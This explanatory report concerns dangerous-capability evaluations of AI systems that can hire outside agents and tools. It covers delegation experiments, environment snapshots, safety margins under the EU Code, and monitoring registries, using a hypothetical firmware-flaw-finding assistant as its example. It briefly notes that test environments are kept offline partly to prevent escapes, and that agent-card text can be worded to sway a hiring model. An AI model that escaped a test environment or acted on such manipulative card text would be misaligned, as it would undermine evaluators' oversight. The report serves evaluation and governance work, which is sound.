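| Never | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| When the system's own model chose | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| At random moments | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| At every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| When the learned controller chose | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Advisor does the whole task | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

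When the system's own model decided when to ask for advice, it did about as well as random timing. It asked fewer than 0.7 times per task on average, mostly in the final third of the work. The controller asked about 2.8 times per software repair, and more than half of those requests came just before the system submitted its answer. Software repair had only 50 test tasks, so each is worth two percentage points, but the researchers ran every condition three times and the gap between 29.3% and 48.0% is large.

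When the researchers raised the consultation budget from four to ten, the success rate of the system that asked at every opportunity rose from 34.0% to about 55% on software repair but fell on customer service.

An evaluator who only gave the executor access to the advisor would have reported 29% for software repair, but the same two models could reach at least 55% with a cruder rule and a larger allowance.

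Of the software repairs that still failed under the learned controller, 58% failed mainly because the executor did not act on relevant advice it had received. This share grew as the advice improved, because fewer of the remaining failures had other causes.

In every condition, the pair did worse than the stronger model, the advisor, working alone. Someone who can use the advisor directly saves money by going through the executor but gains no ability. These experiments did not test a helper with a different strength, like the conversion agent in the four-stage example.

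### Choosing among many possible helpers

A system using an open registry has to work out which of the many helpers is good at what. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of 11 models from seven companies call any of the others during a task, but they rarely did. With only a list of names, a model called another 0.41 times per task on average in a test of general research questions, 0.17 times in one of using software functions and 0.02 times in one of customer service.

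The researchers then varied the information each model had about the other models. With names alone, a model picked the best colleague for the job 14.2% of the time. This rose to 29.5% when it could look up its colleagues' track records on demand, and to 20.8% when the same records were in its instructions from the start. It fell to 7.5% when the model had profiles assembled from public sources, including the vendors' own descriptions. Agent cards contain much the same kind of material as these profiles, so systems may also choose poorly when they rely on them.

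The average success rate on the tasks hardly changed in any of these conditions, probably because the models rarely delegated. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would have raised it by 15 to 31 percentage points. This estimate is deliberately optimistic because it assumes that the model hands over the entire task to the agent with the best record on the main skill involved. They had also not yet run the models without the ability to call other agents, so the experiment does not measure the effect of that ability. The models chose agents from their own company 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

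Delegation can also reduce accuracy when a system could have done the work itself, even if the system chooses when to delegate. *Lost in Delegation* compared a single agent that used its tools directly with set-ups that allowed or required delegation to other agents. Across 32 combinations of model, question set and time period, optional delegation lowered accuracy in 22, raised it in 7 and made no difference in 3. Required delegation lowered it in 21 and raised it in 10.

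Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gave models the choice of answering a question or consulting an expert for a stated score deduction. Models still consulted the expert at the largest deduction, when even a correct expert answer left them with a negative score. Language models are therefore not generally reluctant to ask. How often they ask depends heavily on the setting, so an evaluator cannot assume the rate in a test will match the rate in use.

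Larger teams do not remove these difficulties. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from extra agents levelled off or reversed as teams grew, because the agents repeated one another's work and spent more effort on coordination. Whether a team helps also depends on the structure of the task, as Kim and colleagues found when they compared financial analysis with planning. They also cite a team of five agents that scored 89% on short programming problems. Voting works well on such problems because it can correct individual mistakes before anything else depends on them, whereas in a long job each agent starts from the previous agent's work, including any mistakes.

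### One model in several harnesses

Better use of the same resources can look like a gain in capability. In a December 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gains. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. Those results often allowed only a lower bound, and they had limited confidence in individual estimates. The gains were mostly specific to one kind of task, and some were expensive. An agent harness called LATS improved performance on a programming test by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, but cost about 80 times as much to run. The models in the survey are now several generations old, so its ratios describe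 past gains and are not forecasts.

More recent experiments have directly measured how a fixed model's score changes with its set-up. On Δτ-Bench, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of tasks in Qiao and colleagues' standard set-up and 42.3% in the Codex harness. Codex retrieved 90% of the useful tools, compared with 81% in the standard set-up, with almost the same precision. The researchers also built STEWARD, a manager that keeps a library of procedures up to date and supplies tools and instructions during a task. GPT-5.5 completed 40.8% of tasks with STEWARD. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.2, letting the manager search for more tools during a task raised the success rate by 8.7 points over using only the tools chosen at the start.

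*EvoHarnessBench* includes a stronger intervention called Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness's code using results from practice tasks. With growing pools of specialist agents, it raised success on office tasks from 8.8% to 18.5 ± 2.5% but did not help on software tasks, where success was 3.2%, compared with 4.2% before. When Meta-Harness had the final pool of agents from the beginning, success on office tasks was slightly higher, at 20.3%.

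After adaptation, the lead agent reached up to 89% of the specialists that office tasks needed, compared with 79% before. Better judgement about which specialists were relevant does not explain the gains on these tasks, since about 90% of the specialists it called were needed with or without adaptation, across the methods the researchers tried. Even when the lead agent reached every specialist it needed, 78–86% of attempts failed because it could not combine their work.

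How much a system gains from new resources also depends on the model. At the final stage of the skill streams, systems based on GPT-5 opened almost none of the skills on offer. Claude Code opened 15% and Codex with GPT-5.5 opened 82% when the researchers offered only the skills each task needed. A method that rewrites a system's instructions raised GPT-5's figure to 31%. The skills row in the first table, where success with GPT-5 barely changed, is weak evidence that a larger library of skills is harmless, because the model opened so few of them.

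### No test against a live registry

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the supply of agents and tools. *EvoHarnessBench* only adds capabilities to its pools and leaves replacing and retiring them to future work. Δτ-Bench rules out new abilities by design, the simulated shop uses different tasks for each version, and DecisionBench fixed its list of models on 29 April 2026. Microsoft examined real registries, but it sampled them and tested the tools one at a time, without giving an agent a task.

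Nobody has published an experiment that connects a system with fixed weights, harness, permissions and budget to a public registry and retests it on the same tasks months later. Such a system would face conditions that the experiments leave out, including sellers who exaggerate, agents that require an account, changing prices and unannounced upgrades. Nobody therefore knows how often a new listing fills a gap in what a system can do, or how long the system takes to find it. Until someone measures both, no typical rate can be given for how quickly an evaluation of a system with registry access becomes stale.

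## Recording what the first evaluation covered

Nobody knows how quickly new agents make an evaluation out of date, so evaluators need to record the conditions behind a result in enough detail for someone else to check them later. Reporting that "the assistant found a flaw in 14.6% of attempts" is not enough. A reader in April would also need to know whether the assistant could hire other agents in January, which ones, and how much it could spend.

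In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes practice among its members, which are large AI developers. It warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Developers can respond by leaving a margin below the threshold or by treating the result as valid for a limited time. To choose a sensible margin or time limit, they need to know what the system had access to during the first evaluation.

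### The environment snapshot

An environment snapshot is a dated record of the agents, tools, prices and permissions available during an evaluation. It is most useful alongside a description of the harness, the elicitation effort and the system's score without outside help. The example below uses invented entries for the router assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12–16 January |
| Model and harness | Model release 3.1; harness build 118, with a command line, a file reader and a registry connection |
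| Registries searched | One public registry; 25 saved queries, with the ten listings each returned |
| Agents reachable, with versions | File identifier (card version 0.9), document translator (2.0), log summariser (1.4); underlying models unknown |
| Prices | $0.40, $0.05 and $0.10 a job |
| Agents found but out of reach | Update-file extractor at $9 a job; chip-manual reader that requires a signed contract |
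| Permissions | May search the registry, send users' files to listed agents and pay through the developer's marketplace account; may not sign contracts |
| Spending limit | $2 a job |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for three weeks; best of six sets of instructions; ten attempts at each of 50 routers |
| Unaided score | 14.6% (73 of 500 attempts) |
| Unaided score by stage | Extraction 90%, selection 90%, conversion 20%, flaw-finding 90% |
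| Score with reachable agents | 14.8% (74 of 500 attempts) |

The saved queries matter more than the registry's name, because the assistant can hire only the agents that a search returns. Rerunning the same queries in April would return the new conversion agent. The list of agents that the assistant could not afford or was not permitted to hire shows which price cuts or new permissions could change the result.

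Version numbers are the least reliable entries, because an unannounced upgrade may leave them unchanged. Evaluators can partly make up for this by saving each agent's card and its output on a few fixed jobs. Even a developer's own product names can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes models by month of release, because some products kept using the July versions after the August versions came out.

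A model's score can depend heavily on its access to tools. In the system card for o3, the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI gave factual-accuracy scores from tests without web browsing. When OpenAI later compared o3 with its newer ChatGPT agent, it gave o3 a browser, and o3 scored better. A reader who saw only the two sets of scores might have concluded that o3 itself had improved.

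Evaluators should also check what the system could actually reach, for instance by reading network logs, rather than rely on the intended set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's test systems once had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

The unaided score helps a later evaluator find the cause of a change in performance. If the assistant still scores about 14.6% alone in July but 40% with outside agents, the environment is the likely cause. If its unaided score has also risen, the evaluator should check whether the weights, harness or test changed.

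Much of this fits within reporting that the EU Code already requires. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks developers to describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. It also asks for at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For a system that hires agents, those samples would ideally include the messages it exchanged with them. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

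### Why each attempt failed

A list of failures shows what kind of new agent would matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a way of sorting failures in its 2024 elicitation guidelines. METR wanted a score that reflected what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement by its users or developers. Evaluators first improve the system on a set of practice tasks. They then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three types:

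- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. An example is a software bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to overcome them on the practice tasks, but leave any that occur in the test.
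- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on another. For example, a system may check its work so carefully that it runs out of its token allowance. Evaluators can correct these during the test, or make a reasonable effort on the practice tasks and leave the rest.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them. But they require evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best score and write down why, which is especially useful when the system being tested can hire agents.

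If the router assistant failed at the rates in the snapshot, 427 of its 500 attempts would fail, about 324 of them at the conversion stage. METR's scheme would class these as real failures and leave them in the January score. In April the assistant could fix most of them by hiring one agent. Whether a failure has an easy fix therefore depends partly on which agents are available. An evaluator who had recorded "could not read machine code" as the reason for those 324 failures would know to watch for a listing of an agent that can read it.

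### Four test settings

Evaluators can test a system with no outside agents, with a frozen set of agents, with the live registry, or with a strong stand-in for an agent that may appear later.

| Setting | Cost | Can it be repeated? | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside agents | Computing and staff time only | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights and harness | Misses anything the system gains by hiring |
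| Frozen set | Extra engineering to host the agents or secure fixed versions | Yes, if the versions really stay fixed | Looks realistic but omits newcomers and upgrades |
| Live registry | Agents' fees and security precautions | Not exactly | Reflects the agents available that week |
| Strong stand-in | Expert time or an expensive model | Yes, if the stand-in stays fixed | Can exaggerate future help, and misses gaps nobody thought of |

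Evaluators commonly test dangerous computer-security skills without outside agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra, a model released in September 2026, had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI used an offline version of the test, partly to prevent cheating and escapes from the test environment. Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested Astra without public internet access. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the results don't show what Astra could do by hiring a remote agent.

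A frozen set of agents is hard to build because evaluators can't copy a remote agent whose workings they can't see. They could save its replies and play them back, but a saved reply fits only the request that produced it, and the assistant may word its next request differently. It is more reliable to run agents built on models with downloadable weights, or to pay a provider to keep a particular version available. *EvoHarnessBench* kept its pool of agents under the researchers' control in this way, so they could compare one stage with the next.

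The live registry gives the most realistic result on the day, and with a limit of $2 a job, 500 attempts would cost at most $1,000 in agents' fees. Sending test material to strangers is a larger problem than the cost. A provider could keep the router software or train a model on it, which would spoil the test for later use. In a more dangerous field, the requests might reveal sensitive information. A low score is also hard to interpret, because an important agent might have been offline that week.

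A strong stand-in supplies an ability that no reachable agent has yet. For the router assistant, the simplest stand-in is the original source code, which evaluators provide whenever the assistant needs a conversion. The conversion stage then always succeeds. If the stages are independent, the overall success rate rises from 14.6% to 72.9% (0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9). METR's guidelines let evaluators patch a spurious failure and continue the run. A stand-in test patches a real failure, so evaluators should report its result alongside the ordinary score rather than in place of it.

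A strong AI model could also stand in for the conversion agent. SRE-Bench contains 262 problems that involve working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI found that Astra solved 99.2% of them when it had four attempts at each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. The problems include firmware, the kind of software that runs on routers, so Astra would be a reasonable stand-in. The gap between the two models also shows that a stand-in can go out of date.

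If the system stays clearly below the threshold even with the stand-in, a new agent of that kind is unlikely to push it over the threshold, provided the new agent is no better than the stand-in. If the system crosses the threshold, the developer knows which kind of agent to watch for. Evaluators should also test with stand-ins for all the weak stages at once, since two agents together can add far more than either alone.

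Running more than one of these tests is worthwhile. The unaided test gives a baseline that anyone with the weights and harness can repeat, and the stand-in test gives a rough idea of how much a new agent could add. The live test shows how much of the already available help the system actually uses.

### What published system cards record

Some system cards already give part of a snapshot. OpenAI reports that in its hardest computer-security test, Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (extra agents that the harness runs for Astra). It also had the target's source code and common research tools. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A later evaluator could recreate much of the set-up from these details.

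In a biology test, Astra had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria, and the DNA of their hosts, would evolve. The card reports that Astra scored 13.13 against a threshold of 9.40, on a scale where lower is better. OpenAI gave Astra specialist biology models from the ESM, Evo and Boltz families, but the card does not give their versions, so a reader cannot tell exactly which models Astra was given.

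The card does not list which remote agents Astra could reach in any of its capability tests. Web access might have made some available, but a reader can't tell which. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, and says longer runs, different harnesses and "novel interactions" could improve performance.

The omission matters more for dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. Dots run on Astra, use connected tools and often delegate to subagents. OpenAI tested their alignment and safeguards in their own harness, but for biological and computer-security capabilities it refers to Astra's earlier results. According to the card, a dot's engagement with agents outside its own ecosystem is restricted unless the user explicitly asks for it. This protects ordinary users from unexpected hires but doesn't prevent someone planning an attack from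 asking the dot to use outside agents.

Other developers' public reports also do not appear to include the list of outside agents that a later evaluator would need. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a table comparing eight developers' reports on models from 2025, lists elicitation methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These include tools, harnesses and repeated attempts, but no outside agents. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the only entry is "Not Mentioned". Developers may keep fuller private records. Under the EU Code, the detailed report goes to the European AI Office, which regulates these models, and the public version can be a summary.

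### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap left between a measured result and a threshold to allow for error and later gains. The threshold might be a 50% success rate, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), sample text for developers that sign the EU Code, includes a threshold of this type. A model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, computer-attack problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

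Suppose also that the developer expects new agents and better methods to add 3 percentage points a month, that the next review is six months away, and that the measured score could be 5 points too low. The highest acceptable score is then

50 − (3 × 6) − 5 = 27%.

A system that scores 27% or less can go ahead without the stronger safeguards. This ceiling falls as the time between reviews grows, from 36% at three months to 9% at a year and zero at 15 months. The score to compare with the ceiling is the best one that evaluators obtained in any realistic setting, because a malicious user can choose the setting too.

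The monthly gain is the hardest number to justify. No experiment has measured it on a live registry. A developer could estimate it by keeping an old system unchanged and testing it against successive snapshots of the registry. METR suggested a related check in 2024. Under its guidelines, evaluators are to declare that their margin is large enough, and ideally somebody later compares their projection with what the system achieved. A developer that had underestimated past gains would then have a reason to widen its next margin.

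#### Gains that come in jumps

This calculation assumes that capability rises steadily, but a new agent can raise it all at once. In January, the router assistant scored 14.8% with the agents it could reach, far below the 27% ceiling, so it would pass. After the conversion agent is listed in April, the best achievable result is 65.6%, an increase of about 51 points. The margin allowed for an increase of 18 points over the whole six months.

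An average can hide the risk of a sudden jump. If each month brings a 6% chance of a 50-point jump and no other change, the expected gain is still 3 points a month. Over six months, the chance of at least one jump is 31% (1 − 0.94⁶). A 50-point jump would take any system that scores above zero past the threshold, so no usable ceiling protects against it.

A margin therefore suits gradual gains, such as better instructions and small improvements in existing agents. The stand-in test is more informative about jumps because it measures the effect of filling a particular gap. It doesn't show how soon a real agent will fill that gap, so the developer still has to watch for such an agent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends treating projections of future capability as indicative only, which applies especially to projections that turn occasional jumps into a monthly average.

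#### The cost of wide margins

Wide margins also restrict systems that would have stayed harmless. In the first calculation, every system scoring between 27% and 50% needs stronger safeguards even though it is below the threshold, and some would still be below it at the next review. If gains come only in jumps, 69% of the systems in this range would not have changed by then.

Users bear part of this burden. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's system card for two of its models, complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions causes Fable 5 to hand over to an older model. This is a precaution against misuse, not a margin on a test score, but it has the same drawback because a rule broad enough to catch most dangerous requests also catches many harmless ones.

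The objection is a good reason to choose narrow safeguards, but it does little to justify having no margin. Without withdrawing the router assistant, a worried developer could review it every three months, or stop it from hiring unapproved agents for security work while leaving its other uses alone. An approved list would keep out new agents, but it wouldn't block unannounced upgrades to agents already on the list.

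### Margins and conditions in the EU Code

The EU Code requires its signatories to use a safety margin. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, developers define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

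- changes in the sources of risk, with "capability improvements after the time of assessment" as an example;
- errors in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a record of inaccurate results from similar assessments;
- weaknesses in safeguards, which people may get around or switch off.

Samwald and colleagues require the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but do not set a number, so a developer could defend the 23 points in the example or a very different figure. But they list access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", among the possible sources of risk. A developer whose model will hire agents would therefore find it hard to argue that gains from new agents fall outside the margin.

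The Code applies to companies that provide models, which may not be the companies that build assistants with them. But model providers must consider the software they can reasonably foresee others building around their models. Their tests must also match the expected tool access, based on the uses they plan and on uses of similar models that they know about and can't rule out for their own. These provisions don't require providers to list the remote agents that were reachable during a test.

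Measure 7.2 comes closer to addressing stale evaluations. Before release, a developer has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the occurrence of one of those conditions is a reason to update the report.

A condition such as "outside agents become much more capable" would be of little use, because two people could disagree for months about whether it had happened. A usable condition refers to something that the developer can check against the snapshot. For the router assistant, the developer might write that its January conclusion no longer holds if:

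1. an agent that the assistant can find and hire within its permissions and $2 limit correctly converts at least 60% of a fixed set of router programs;
2. the developer raises the spending limit, allows the assistant to sign contracts, or connects it to another registry;
3. in any month, more than 5% of the security work that the assistant delegates goes to agents that are not in the January snapshot.

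The 60% in condition 1 comes from the scores for each stage. If the assistant always uses an agent that converts a share *c* of programs correctly, its total success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × *c* × 0.9, or 0.729*c*. This rate reaches 45%, the threshold minus the 5 points of measurement error, when *c* is about 62%. Rounding down to 60% gives a slightly earlier warning. The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that the assistant finds flaws in converted code as easily as in ordinary source code. Because the condition applies to any agent within reach, it also covers price cuts and unannounced upgrades, provided the developer keeps testing known agents on the same programs.

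Condition 2 covers the developer's own changes, which make the January list of reachable agents out of date. Condition 3 is for gaps that nobody foresaw. For example, a new agent might find flaws directly in machine code, making conversion unnecessary. Condition 1 would not cover this agent, but condition 3 would apply once the assistant began sending it enough work. The 5% limit is a judgement, and a developer whose system is closer to its threshold would want a lower one.

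## Tracking which outside agents and tools become available

The developer's January conclusion about the router assistant lapses once the assistant can hire an agent that converts 60% of router programs. The developer can apply that condition only if it notices when such an agent appears. Public counts now include hundreds of thousands of tools and agents that AI systems can connect to, though most are tools and many do not work.

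### What the public counts cover

The longest series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools published on 19,388 MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein gathered 73,338 candidates by searching GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then adding entries from Smithery, a tool registry. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred projects and had a language model check that each remaining entry was a real server with clearly described tools, which left about a quarter of the candidates.

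Stein also estimated use from monthly downloads from two public libraries of software packages. The share going to action tools, which change something outside the model (by sending an email or editing a file, for example), rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter summary of the work, gives the starting share as 24%. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures, and the estimate treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. It also leaves out anything that systems reach over a network without installing, including remote agents, so it can't show how often systems use those agents.

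The largest count is in *Automation's Early Footprint* (September 2026), by the AI company Cohere. It covers 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings, which Cohere collected from seven public directories in May, counting a server once even if several directories listed it. Cohere found that its collection included 85% of the 56,053 servers in MCPZoo, an earlier collection. The other 8,400 or so may have closed by May, or the seven directories may never have listed them.

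For remote agents, the nearest equivalent is a list kept by APIs.io, a directory of online services. In September 2026 its page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers with an agent card, the file that describes a remote agent to possible clients. The cards advertised 2,667 skills. APIs.io judged that 258 cards conformed to version 1.0 of the A2A standard and that 124 had a serious structural fault. Another 36 were at an outdated web address where a current client would not look.

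Some of those 124 cards may be valid. APIs.io counts the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error, but Rijo lists it among the main fields of the current card. Conformance also tests only a card's format, not how well the agent works.

### Why the counts do not form a growth curve

The almost fourfold increase in tools between the two large counts, from February to May 2026, probably comes mostly from differences in which servers each census included. Cohere included more than six times as many servers as Stein, who had discarded nearly three-quarters of the candidates. Comparing Stein's 73,338 unfiltered candidates with Cohere's 123,069 listings gives a 1.7-fold increase, but that comparison isn't fair either, because Cohere had already removed duplicates. The APIs.io figure isn't comparable with either count because it counts providers, and only those in the directory's own network.

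Even counts of a single registry can disagree. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 50,985 agents on the Base blockchain in May 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 40,591 there in August. The most likely reason for the difference is that one team read each registration from the blockchain, while the other took totals from a public interface.

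Growth within one series is safer to quote. Stein's total rose 36-fold in 13 months, from 4,888 tools in January 2025. But the early totals omit servers that closed before Stein collected the data, which lowers the count. They also include tools that developers added later, because those tools carry the server's original date, and this raises the count.

The two large censuses count tools, which can fill gaps in a system's abilities just as agents can. One of the servers in Stein's census, ghidramcp, connects AI systems to Ghidra, a free program that turns machine code into readable code. The router assistant is weak at this stage, so its developer needs to watch for tools as well as agents.

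### Listed, working, useful and used

Many marketplace listings are unusable. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from several marketplaces and found 8,656 (49.1%) valid. The others were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable. At one marketplace, MCP Market, only 26.4% of servers were valid.

Registration counts can overstate how many agents are available. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 agent registrations across three blockchains, but only roughly 12,000 (7%) had a valid file and at least one declared service, and a declared service may still not respond. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the registrations.

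An entry that works today may also stop working within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the open internet, confirmed 464 live servers in one round of tests. About three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) were unreachable. Many were temporary set-ups on shared hosting services.

Whether a working tool is useful depends on the job. Cohere used a language model to assess whether each tool could complete an entire task listed in a US government database of occupations. By this measure, about 18,000 tools (2.6%) could. The test excludes tools that handle one step of a process while a person coordinates the rest. A tool that only converts machine code might fail it but could still take the router assistant past its threshold. A developer therefore has to compare each tool with the stages where its own system is weak, rather than rely on a general measure of usefulness.

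There is less evidence of use. Jin and colleagues examined x402, a payment method designed for software that buys services from other software. In 30 days they found 11.64 million payments on the Base blockchain, worth $639,049, or about 5 cents each. There were about five times as many sellers (84,314) as buyers (16,892), and the average buyer spent about $38. These figures cover only one blockchain and one currency. They also show only which digital wallets paid each other, so a buyer may have been an ordinary program with no AI in it.

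### How much agents hire each other

Hiring between agents still seems limited. Rijo's November 2026 guide to A2A reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. This is weak evidence because the figure comes from a picture caption that names neither the firms nor the survey behind it, but it is consistent with the short list at APIs.io. Advertising companies, which have designed their own agent protocols, are not far along either, according to Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising technology company Adform (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). He estimates that a custom connection for one kind of advertising deal takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. If that is about right, companies have a strong reason to adopt a shared standard eventually.

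The organisations that promote A2A describe faster progress. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that large cloud platforms have built in support for the protocol and that companies use it in production. Google had named just over 50 partners at the launch a year earlier. However, the Linux Foundation was the protocol's host, and an organisation can support a protocol without sending much work through it.

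Marketplaces for agents have also opened. In June 2026, after a private trial with fifty service firms, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one where agents can find, hire and pay each other (Ramesh, 2026, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*). Several of the agents on the APIs.io list already charge per call. One sells small software services starting at a tenth of a cent, and another, Macaroon Network, runs a marketplace where sellers get paid only if the result passes a test stated in the listing. Stein found that the number of MCP servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

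Ways for AI systems to hire outside agents are spreading faster than evidence that anyone uses them. For most systems today, a sudden gain in capability is probably more likely to come from new tools than from hired agents. That could change quickly once a popular assistant comes with an account on a marketplace where it can hire agents.

### A watch procedure

Public listings can give early warning of new tools. Stein notes that an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. A developer that wants such warning could follow four steps, shown here for the router assistant.

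1. **Collect new listings.** The developer reruns the 25 queries it saved in January and gathers new entries from other directories that users could connect to the assistant. There are many of these. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found 41 directories that listed at least 100 outside MCP servers, needed no login and allowed automated collection. Since servers can vanish within days, the developer should collect every day or two and save a copy of each listing.
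2. **Sort them by weak stage.** A language model reads each description and judges whether the tool or agent could convert machine code. The question has to be about the stage itself, because categories mislead. Stein's classification put ghidramcp under scientific research and technical analysis, so someone who watched only the software category would have missed it.
3. **Try the promising ones on harmless probe tasks.** Evaluators write 20 small programs, turn them into machine code and ask the candidate to convert them back. They have the original source to check the answers against, and no stranger receives any sensitive test material.
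4. **Escalate.** A candidate that passes goes to whoever is responsible for the January conclusion, along with its price and probe results. That person runs it on the full set of router programs and checks whether the assistant can find and pay for it.

The pass mark for the probe should be lower than the 60% in the developer's condition, because with only 20 programs, an agent that meets the condition could score below 60% by chance. With a pass mark of 9 out of 20, an agent that converts 60% of such programs on average passes 94% of the time, while one that converts 20%, no better than the assistant alone, passes 1% of the time.

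The developer should also keep the best result so far for each weak stage, so that it can test promising agents in combination.

### The monthly load

Stein's 177,436 tools over 16 months come to about 11,000 a month. If the sorting step wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant tools, the developer gets about 110 false alarms a month.

Suppose that five new tools a month can convert machine code, and the sort catches four of them. Then only 4 of about 114 alarms are real. At the assistant's limit of $2 a job, probing one candidate with 20 programs costs at most $40, so probing them all costs up to $4,560. If staff spend half an hour on each candidate, opening an account and checking the results, they spend 57 hours in total, about a third of one person's working month. The probe removes nearly all the false alarms, and perhaps one false alarm a month reaches the final step.

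The average understates how many tools were added in recent months because the supply was growing. If the supply grew by the same percentage every month from January 2025, about 43,000 tools were added in February 2026.

| What the developer sorts | New entries a month | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, average over 16 months | 11,100 | 110 |
| Tools, February 2026, assuming steady percentage growth | 43,000 | 430 |
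| Servers, average over 16 months | 1,200 | 12 |

Sorting whole servers rather than individual tools cuts the work to about a ninth, because servers in Stein's census had nine tools on average. The risk is overlooking an important tool on a server whose other tools are unimportant.

The 1% rate is an assumption, and a developer should measure its own rate on a hand-checked sample. When Stein had a language model label tools as reading, reasoning or acting, human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels. Whether a tool converts machine code is a narrower and probably easier question, but a 5% rate would still produce 550 false alarms in an average month. A stricter filter would reduce false alarms but miss more of the tools that matter.

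The work of tracking tools is also likely to grow as AI makes them easier to build. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

### What a watch misses

The sorting step depends on what providers write about themselves. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes how a hiring agent puts the free text of a card straight into the language model that decides whom to hire. A watcher's sorting model reads the same text, so a provider could word a card to influence it. Modest or vague descriptions are worse for the watcher than exaggerated ones. An exaggerated claim wastes one probe, but a capable agent listed as a "file helper" is never probed.

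The developer can probe a random sample of the rejected listings, but this only catches common mistakes. If none of 300 sampled rejects passes, then at 95% confidence up to 1% of all rejects, or about 110 tools a month, could still be useful.

Customer ratings are an unreliable guide to which agents to track. On the ERC-8004 registry, Xiong and colleagues found that building or destroying an agent's reputation typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, depending on the blockchain. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Anyone who skipped badly rated agents could miss a good one whose competitor had paid for bad reviews.

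Duplicate listings add work and are hard to remove. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three directories and found 862 servers listed in all three and 3,494 listed only in the largest, MCP.so. A developer who watched only one directory would miss many servers, but watching all three would turn up many duplicates. On ERC-8004, 98,702 agents with usable descriptions shared only 14,530 distinct ones. When merging copies, the developer should keep each one's price and access terms, since the assistant may be able to afford only the cheapest. The developer may also be unable to copy a whole directory. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) could collect only part of MCP Market because the site limits how fast visitors can request pages.

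If a customer connects the router assistant to a private registry, only the customer and the registry's operator can see what is on it. Cohere points out that companies build servers for their own systems and never publish them. The developer could require customers to report new agents that do security work, or look for unfamiliar names in its own logs of the assistant's delegated tasks.

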